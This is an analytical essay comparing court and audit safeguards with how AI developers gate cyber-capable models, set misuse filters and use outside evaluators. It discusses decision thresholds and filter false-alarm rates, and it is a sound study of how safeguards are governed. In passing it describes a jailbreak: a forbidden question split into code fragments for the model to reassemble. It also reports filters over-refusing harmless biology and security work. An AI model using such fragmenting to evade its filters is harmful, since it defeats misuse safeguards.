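# Institutional safeguards for dual-use AI: lessons from courts and other high-stakes institutions

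## Why courts are a model for governing dual-use AI

A technology is dual-use when the same capability serves both legitimate and harmful uses. Wiretapping equipment that lets detectives hear a kidnapper arrange a ransom also lets them, or anyone else who obtains it, listen to a journalist or a rival candidate. A newer example is an AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software. An intruder can use the list of flaws as easily as the engineer who has to repair them.

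General-purpose AI models can do so many kinds of task that nobody can list their uses in advance. A model that finds flaws in code can also write code, summarise contracts and help with homework. Its developer can train it to refuse some requests or add a filter that blocks them. But a filter can check little beyond the request, and in security work a defender and an attacker may type the same words. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, by the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledges that it is hard to build safeguards that are both strong and precise enough, because cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats risk as depending on who the user is and how much access they have, as well as on what the model can do.

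Questions about who may use a power, and who checks that use, call for institutional safeguards. Unlike technical filters, these are rules, roles or procedures that limit how people may use a power, such as a licence or a right of appeal. Justice systems have long experience with them because their own powers are dual-use. A state that can search homes and lock people up can use those powers to stop a murderer or to ruin an opponent.

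### Two kinds of abuse

Tools can be abused both by people who should not have access, such as a thief with stolen credentials or a customer who lies about their purpose, and by the people who control them. A police chief can tap critics' phones, a company can keep a powerful model from a competitor, and an official can make access a reward for loyalty. Preventing the first kind of abuse can make the second easier, because nearly every check on users gives somebody else more information or discretion.

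Monitoring is a small example. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its restricted model. A security company's data may well include flaws its clients have not yet repaired. The records help a reviewer catch an attacker, but they would also be valuable to a dishonest employee or a government with the power to demand them. Anthropic plans an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own systems, which would reduce the exposure while still checking for misuse.

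American nuclear secrecy went wrong in a much more damaging way. Officials used rules written to keep secrets from foreign powers against domestic critics. After the Second World War, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default until officials reviewed and released them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on how Americans managed three earlier technologies, describes what followed. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities used selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies to pursue members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, who had lobbied for civilian control. Officials often refused to give the scientists' lawyers information relevant to their cases, on the pretext of national security. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built its own bomb within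 a few years, with help from wartime espionage. The essay also suggests that excessive secrecy sped up the arms race, but this is harder to establish because we can't observe what would have happened with less secrecy.

### One criminal case, from suspicion to later review

Courts are a useful model mainly because much of their procedure restrains the people who hold power. Suppose detectives in an American city suspect a bookkeeper of stealing from her employer. The details vary by country, but most legal systems have some version of each stage of such a case.

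The detectives need specific facts before they may detain her even briefly, which guards against stops based on a hunch or a grudge. To search her home, they normally need a warrant from an independent judge that names the place and the things they are looking for, so that they cannot search everything she owns until they find something incriminating. If prosecutors charge her, they must tell her the accusation and, for a serious crime, usually persuade a grand jury or a judge that they have enough evidence to proceed. This limits charges meant only to frighten or detain her. At trial, they must prove her guilt beyond reasonable doubt while her lawyer examines the evidence and questions the witnesses, because otherwise she could go to prison on an official's word. If the jury convicts her, she can ask a higher court to review the record for legal errors, so that a careless or biased judge's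 mistakes can be corrected. If new evidence appears years later, such as proof that a ledger was forged, she may be able to have the case reopened, which matters because institutions rarely look for their own mistakes.

All of these checks bind police, prosecutors and judges without abolishing their power. Detectives with a good case still get their warrant. But in practice, most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so most defendants never reach trial, and its safeguards protect them only indirectly.

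Courts have also had to deal with seductive new technology. In 1922 James Frye, on trial for murder, said that his confession had been coerced, and a lie-detector test supported him. The judge refused to admit the result. A federal court then held that scientific evidence must come from methods generally accepted among scientists, a standard the polygraph did not meet. Issues in Science and Technology describes the device's use outside the courtroom, where no such rule applied. In 1983, the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year to screen people for jobs. The safeguard seems to have worked well in court but did very little to protect job applicants.

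This is roughly what a historical comparison can show: that a safeguard was workable, what burdens it imposed, where its reach ended and how people got round it. It cannot supply a success rate for AI, and it is weak evidence of cause and effect. The same essay describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, held months of public meetings on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before passing an ordinance in February 1977. The city then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The essay gives the meetings much of the credit for public trust, perhaps rightly, but Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and one city's experience is not enough to separate the two explanations. The ordinance came two years after scientists met at Asilomar, California, to propose their own rules. By comparison, the median gap between a leading AI lab's major releases in 2026 was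 49 days, by one tracker's count in R&D World (2026).

### What the models can do in late 2026

The current restrictions date from April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview, its newest frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering and had written working exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in, for many of them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

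Mozilla's experience supports this. R&D World reported that the company fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times the number found with an earlier Claude model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, measuring the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the test suite could barely measure them. AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of two ranges in six of ten attempts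 and the other, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The timed tasks understate what the models can do because AISI capped the computing budget. The range results may overstate it because the ranges had no active defenders, so they don't show how a model would fare against a well-guarded bank.

On September 1, OpenAI classed a model, Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. The attack only required the browser to open a file. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).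 It had planned to limit the most advanced security work at first to a small group of testers, and it warned that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defence.

Anthropic's sale of one underlying model in two versions clearly shows the institutional part of the problem. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas, and sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. A customer's use of the model therefore depends on Anthropic's judgment of that customer.

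### Who decides on access

Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and because defenders needed time to repair their software first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the restriction was necessary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that others saw a publicity stunt. It adds that OpenAI had already restricted a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages over fears of propaganda. Commercial motive and real caution can coexist, and the test results make the caution hard to dismiss.

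Anthropic itself chose who got access first. It began with launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which had by then reached more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI took a somewhat different approach in April, opening its programme to thousands of individual defenders who could verify their identity. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Both companies now give the restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, and Anthropic has offered three tiers of this vetted access since October 6.

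Government involvement grew over the summer. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump asked developers to give the US government up to 30 days with the most capable models before other trusted partners received them. The review was voluntary and tied to a classified measure of cyber capability. Ten days later, RUSI reports, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversal as volatile. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small preview at the government's request and, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, received the go-ahead for the broad launch in July.

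How far this control extends is disputed. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC story, based on two unnamed sources, that the government must now approve the companies' lists of partners, but the White House calls participation voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because the government finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. RUSI complains that people denied access to AI do not know the criteria and have no clear way to contest the decision. A court that licensed searches under unpublished rules would be open to the same complaint.

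There is also a limit to what any gatekeeper can restrict, because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it beyond the developer's control. In tests that AISI published in the summer of 2026, two of the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### A developer and a twelve-person firm

A hypothetical case will serve as the running example. A developer has a model that finds flaws in software and writes exploits for them. It sells a public version with filters that block most exploit work, and a restricted version to applicants it has vetted. A twelve-person security firm that tests the systems of regional hospitals and small manufacturers applies for the restricted version. Its staff routinely write exploits because clients often put off an expensive repair until someone demonstrates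 that an intruder could get in.

The developer does not know the firm or its clients, and the firm has no lobbyist. It might be what it appears to be, a front for a criminal group, or an honest company with one employee who would sell an exploit. Turning away an honest firm would be a wrongful restriction. The hospitals would get weaker testing, and the firm would lose work to larger competitors that already have access. If the developer lets in a dishonest firm, that would be a missed misuse, and strangers would bear most of the damage.

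The developer also has its own interests. It sells an automated security scanner built on the same model, as Anthropic does with Claude Security, so the applicant is also a small competitor. A government office may want to see the list of approved customers. When the application arrives, the developer's reviewer has a form, a company registration and two client references, and cannot know what the firm will ask the model to do a month later.

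## Choosing which mistakes to risk

The reviewer with the security firm's application will sometimes be wrong, whatever rule the developer sets. If the rule is to approve any firm with a company registration and two references, some criminals will get in. If the rule also requires audited accounts and five years of trading, it will keep out more criminals, along with many honest small firms. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but gathering it takes time and money, and the reviewer eventually has to decide with what is available. A developer faces the same choice with a filter that scores each request for signs of misuse. Lowering the score at which the filter blocks requests will stop more misuse but also block more legitimate requests.

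Anthropic set its filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a "safety margin." The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5, the public model it released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

### How much proof the law asks for

Courts require more proof for more severe measures. To stop the bookkeeper briefly, American detectives need reasonable suspicion based on specific facts, which is the lowest standard. To arrest her or search her home, they need probable cause, a fair probability that she committed the crime or that the evidence is there. If her employer sues to get the money back, it must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its account is more likely than not to be true. American courts require clear and convincing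 evidence, a considerably higher standard, before they commit someone to a psychiatric hospital or permanently end a parent's rights over a child. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard.

The required standard of proof rises with the harm a mistake would do. A mistaken stop briefly detains and embarrasses an innocent person, while a mistaken conviction can take away years of someone's life. Police also use stops to find out whether they have a case, so a high standard for stops would leave them unable to meet the higher standards later. In a 1970 Supreme Court opinion, Justice John Harlan wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of errors in each direction, or how much harm each does.

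Courts rarely put numbers on standards of proof. According to Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2025), scholars usually place proof beyond reasonable doubt between 90% and 99%, but jurors may understand it quite differently. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite many mock-jury studies and surveys of judges in which laypeople and lawyers disagreed widely about what the phrase means, so one defendant may be convicted and another acquitted on substantially identical facts. A developer that tells its reviewers to look for "reasonable grounds to suspect misuse" should expect similar disagreement. A filter at least applies the same threshold to everyone, although the developer can change it overnight. The Supreme Court, by contrast, has ruled out setting standards of proof case by case, because both sides need to know from the start how a court will divide the risk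 of error.

### Working out the threshold

Suppose there is a probability *p* that a request is misuse. Call the cost of a wrongful restriction *W* and the cost of a missed misuse *M*. If the developer restricts the request, it makes a mistake only when the user is legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it allows the request, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

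*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If a missed misuse is 99 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the threshold falls to 1/100, and the developer should restrict anything with more than a 1% chance of being misuse. The same formula can therefore justify acquitting people who are probably guilty and blocking users who are almost certainly innocent.

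*W* and *M* are each a difference between two outcomes. *W* is how much worse it is to restrict a legitimate user than to leave that user alone, and *M* is how much worse it is to miss a misuse than to stop it. Jellema gives an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who values a false conviction at −10, a false acquittal at −1, a correct acquittal at 0 and a correct conviction at +1. False convictions are still ten times as bad as false acquittals, but *M* is now 2, the distance from −1 to +1, so the threshold drops to 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable values for the correct outcomes give thresholds from 55% to 95%, even with Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio unchanged.

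People also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Jellema describes a study in which researchers asked psychiatrists and former psychiatric patients about the use of restraints in hospitals. The median patient thought that one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. In the formula, those answers give thresholds of about 99% for the patient and 12.5% for the psychiatrist. A developer worried about headlines and a small firm worried about its contracts might well disagree just as much, but only the developer sets the filter.

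### What Blackstone's ratio leaves open

A court that follows the 91% threshold will not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that this threshold can lead to any ratio of errors, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. The ratio depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. With the same 91% threshold, every error would be a wrongful acquittal if police charged only guilty people, and a wrongful conviction if they charged only innocent people. Similarly, a developer has to count how many honest users it blocks, because it cannot work out that number from how bad it considers each kind of mistake.

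Ten is not a special number either. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* reports that proposed ratios have ranged from one to 1,000, with Benjamin Franklin at 100. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, finds no fully persuasive justification for the principle today. Epps argues, in part, that the principle worsens a known failure in the politics of criminal justice, which hurts defendants as well as the public. Epps concedes that the size of these effects is uncertain, but thinks they could outweigh the benefits. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, replies that nobody wants exactly ten guilty people to go free, and that the maxim only expresses a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. That seems a fair defence of the maxim, and a jury can work with a general preference. But a filter needs a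 cut-off, and any cut-off implies some view of how bad each kind of mistake is, even if nobody has written it down.

### A filter whose alarms are nearly all false

Using the threshold requires an estimate of *p*, and people estimate it badly by intuition when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. This catch rate is realistic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in automated tests, filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

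The filter flags 95 of the 100 malicious requests and 1% of the 999,900 legitimate ones, which is 9,999. That makes 10,094 flags, of which 95, or 0.94%, are correct. A reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged requests for every malicious one.

The filter is useful, since a flag raises the probability of misuse almost a hundredfold. But the starting probability, which statisticians call the base rate, is only one in 10,000, so the probability after a flag is still slightly under 1%. Even a developer that considers a missed misuse 99 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, and so has a threshold of 1%, should not refuse a request on this flag alone.

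A second check with the same error rates could review only the flagged requests. If its mistakes were independent of the filter's, it would flag about 90 of the 95 malicious requests and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate ones. About 47% of the requests flagged by both would then be malicious, but the two checks together would miss about ten malicious requests, compared with five for the filter alone.

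In practice the gain is usually much smaller, because checks tend to make the same mistakes. When a penetration tester, someone paid to break into a client's systems, asks for an exploit, one filter flags the request as an attack and the next will probably flag it for the same reason. Suppose the extra check wrongly flags half of the legitimate requests that the filter wrongly flagged. The developer is left with about 90 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, so less than 2% of the requests that fail both checks are malicious. A human reviewer who sees the filter's verdict before reading the request may add just as little.

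*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Anthropic's checks overlap. Two filters built from separate language models tended to rank jailbreak attempts similarly. A filter overlapped less with a probe, a small detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity, and pairing a filter with a probe stopped more attacks than pairing two filters. The test used only jailbreak attempts, so it bears more directly on missed misuse than on false alarms. Still, the result suggests looking for a different kind of evidence before adding another check of the same kind. For a security firm, that evidence might be a signed contract with the hospital whose systems it is testing.

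The catch rate isn't fixed either, since attackers adapt. Cunningham and colleagues describe people who split a forbidden question into fragments, scattered them through computer code and told the model to put them back together. A filter that read only the incoming message could miss the question.

### Matching the response to the evidence

So far the developer has had only one way to restrict a request. But asking an honest user a question burdens them much less than banning them, so each response has its own *W* and therefore its own threshold. The figures below are invented, and assume that a missed misuse does 1,000 units of harm and that each response would stop the misuse completely.

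| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Restrict when the probability of misuse exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | 1 | 0.1% |
| Delay for a day's review | 5 | 0.5% |
| Refuse the request | 50 | 4.8% |
| Ban the user | 10,000 | 91% |

One flag, at 0.94%, justifies a question or a short delay. Two independent flags, at 47%, justify a refusal. Neither justifies a ban, which on these numbers requires as much certainty as a conviction under Blackstone's ratio. Some attackers will lie when asked about their purpose, but even if the question stopped only half of them, the threshold for asking it would rise only to about 0.2%, still well below 0.94%. The answer may also give the reviewer new evidence, much as a brief stop does for the police.

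Criminal law already does something like this. Teichman (2018) describes offences designed to require, in effect, less proof and to carry lighter punishments, so that the severity of a punishment rises roughly with the probability that the defendant deserves it.

But small burdens add up. The twelve-person firm writes exploits all day, so if the developer questions it about every one, the total burden is more than one unit.

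Anthropic's main graduated response is to hand a flagged request to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this a far better experience than an outright refusal, and for most users it probably is. This fallback lowers *W*, which justifies flagging more requests. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, found that developers using the API got a refusal unless they switched the fallback on.

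### How often deployed filters misfire

Published rates for AI misuse filters range from 0.036% to nearly 100%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the filters cover and what the testers counted.

Filters that block only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have the lowest false-alarm rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that their filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's chat service. They chose its settings by capping false alarms on several test sets and then catching as many jailbreaks as possible under the cap. This method is practical, but it leaves unstated how harmful a missed jailbreak is compared with a false alarm.

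Cunningham and colleagues then tested a newer system on a month of real traffic from December 2025, without letting its decisions affect users. A first stage that needed little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stricter one, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. They did not report how many flagged queries were harmless, but false alarms made up at most 0.05% of all queries, or 500 in a million. Differences in tuning or measurement probably explain much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the team's rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of queries, and two designs in between flagged 0.038% and 0.036%.

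Fable 5's filters were much broader, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered the fallback in under 5% of sessions, each of which can contain many requests. The Batch reported much higher rates in outside tests. One company's general index triggered the fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, and a test of long computer tasks triggered it on about 35%. Another company's biology and cybersecurity questions were refused nearly 100% of the time. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure because the tests contained far more science and security work than an average customer's day. For the same reason, a security firm would probably have triggered the filters more often than the 5% figure suggests.

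None of those figures separates false alarms from justified ones. An anonymous test from the same period, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, comes closer because it used 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. It answered all 60 questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The test covered only 15 questions per subject at one point in time, so the exact rates mean little. But the pattern fits Anthropic's later acknowledgement, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

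Security professionals had more trouble with real work than the exam questions suggest. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian and drawing on TechCrunch, quotes an IBM researcher who complained that Fable would not even read a blog post. Another veteran said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to the weaker model. These complaints don't show how often this happens, but they describe the kind of work the imagined firm does every day.

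Some later changes made the safeguards trigger more often, and others less often. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding. In August a retrained biology filter cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model released that month, claims fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but says its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5. A developer can make any filter trigger less often by letting more misuse through. Anthropic checked that the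 new biology filter still generally caught harmful requests, but knowing the percentage of misuse it missed would make the improvement much easier to judge.

### When the harm could be catastrophic

One objection to this arithmetic is that the threshold approaches zero as *M* grows. If a misuse could kill millions of people, the developer should apparently block every request that has any chance of contributing to it. Since no request is certainly innocent, it should block them all, whatever the evidence about a particular user. Anthropic reasoned partly this way about biology, blocking nearly everything because the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic."

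But *M* is the expected harm that a particular restriction prevents, which is much smaller than the harm from the worst possible outcome. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, one malicious request in 100,000 would lead to one, and nine times out of ten the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Then *M* is $10,000. If a refusal costs a legitimate user $20, the threshold is about 0.2%. That is low, but the developer should still answer an unflagged request in the worked example, which has about a 0.0005% chance of being malicious. It should refuse a flagged one, for which the chance is 0.94%.

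The answer can depend heavily on what other tools the attacker has. Anthropic examined the Amazon report and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, because it was trying to get its model back on the market, but the principle is still sound. Anthropic has built it into a draft scale of jailbreak severity, which gives the lowest rating to any technique that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. On this scale, a jailbreak that exposed the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

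Restrictions can also contribute to disasters because they take tools from defenders too, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. If a filter stops the twelve-person firm from demonstrating a flaw, and the hospital therefore doesn't fix it, the chance of a later attack belongs in *W*. Anyone who treats *M* as infinite would have to consider treating *W* as infinite too, and if both are infinite, the formula gives no answer.

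When the formula gives an extreme answer, people tend to adjust the costs, as Jellema did in work on preventive detention. Jellema imagined a law that could hold repeat violent offenders for up to two years, and first assumed that failing to detain a dangerous person was ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. This gave a threshold of about 10%, which Jellema judged "far too low". The ten-to-one ratio came from an example that compared three days in hospital with a killing, so Jellema made the two errors more nearly equal and arrived at about 50%. Adjusting the costs until the answer looks right is somewhat circular, but it forces anyone who wants a lower threshold to say which cost they think is larger, and why.

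The objection is strongest where a model offers help that nobody can get elsewhere and one success could kill a great many people. A threshold near zero may be right there, but the developer then stops weighing how suspicious each user is and in effect bans a whole category of work, including legitimate work. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treated exploit writing in much this way, although the company accepted that writing exploits is part of a security professional's ordinary job. It planned to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". The twelve-person firm could not get help by rewording its request and would have to show the developer who it was.

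## Independent judges, auditors and tested evidence

Suppose the twelve-person firm gets access and a filter later flags its work. The developer, which wrote the rules and built the filter, will decide whether the firm broke the rules, choose the penalty and hear any complaint. It also sells a scanner that competes with the firm. Courts have a rule against this, *nemo judex in causa sua* (nobody may judge their own case).

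### Nobody may judge their own case

An early English example comes from the College of Physicians, which decided who could practise medicine in London in the early 1600s. It fined Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, for practising without its licence, and had him jailed when he carried on. The college kept half of such fines. In 1610 the judge Edward Coke objected that its officers were judging a case in which they were also a party, and the court sided with Bonham.

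A judge can be disqualified without proof of bias. During Prohibition, an Ohio mayor tried Ed Tumey for possessing alcohol and earned $12 from the conviction, but would have earned nothing from an acquittal. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1927 because the arrangement could tempt an average person in the mayor's place. It held that Tumey was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. Not requiring proof of bias makes sense because outsiders can rarely tell why someone made a decision. A developer's ban on a security firm looks the same whether it is meant to protect the public or to remove a competitor.

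Modern government often departs from the rule that whoever investigates a case should not judge it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes administrative agencies that make rules, investigate breaches and judge cases because legislatures and courts lack their expertise. In 1975 the US Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to judge a doctor it had investigated. Courts make this arrangement more tolerable by reviewing what agencies do. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency got the chemistry right can still check that it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, rather than ones it made up afterwards. In formal federal cases, the law also bars officials who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it.

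An AI company has a similar combination of powers over its customers, but its decisions get much less review. A banned customer might sue for breach of contract, but terms of service usually give the company wide discretion. The company could copy the separation inside agencies by sending appeals to someone who had no part in the ban and doesn't report to the sales team. That would catch some careless decisions. But the reviewer would still work for a company that profits when the small firm loses business, so the firm would have good reason to want an outside reviewer for a permanent ban.

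Developers also judge themselves when they decide a model is safe enough to release. The usual remedy is an outside auditor, but an auditor who depends on the client may be little better than none.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly outside audits since 1996. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose certification for a false report.

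But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

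Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

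To check audits done under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants. There, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than much lower ones.

The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform than at control plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

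Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully for the plants in the reformed system, which suggests that the reform did more than attract honest auditors. Higher pay also doesn't seem enough to explain the change, because the average fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them.

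They tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, and without back-checks a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The study also took place in one state, with a regulator that could cut off a plant's water and electricity, so we can infer little about AI from the size of the effects.

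### What an AI audit could copy

The structure of the Gujarat scheme carries over to AI better than its numbers do. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign evaluators from an approved list at a fixed fee. A developer then couldn't drop an evaluator because of a bad report. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat because only a handful of organisations are qualified and each has its own speciality, but even a fixed rotation would remove most of the developer's choice.

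Back-checks would take fairly little work. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on a model and misreports ten of them. If a second evaluator repeats ten of the 50, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one misreported test is about 92%. The second evaluator could still miss the misreporting if the tests give different results each time, but the first would be taking a considerable risk of being caught.

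Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder, because no instrument can measure the true danger of an AI model the way a laboratory can measure a pollutant in a water sample. An evaluator paid to agree with a second evaluator might learn to make safe, conventional judgments. For now, this part of the reform probably suits only narrow questions with a right answer, such as whether a known jailbreak still works.

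### How outside evaluators work in 2026

In September 2026, frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is one of four organisations that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named on November 16. The others are METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them.

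Payment arrangements for these AI evaluators look better than those for the auditors in Gujarat. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR spent the autumn inside Anthropic on similar terms, with free use of the company's models but no fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Refusing a fee removes the most obvious motive to please the client, but an evaluator that wants to return the next year still has a reason to do so.

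Goodfire is a less clear case. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A financial auditor in that position would have a serious conflict of interest.

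The developer still controls who gets access and what they can see. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. For six weeks from early December, the team can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The team can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

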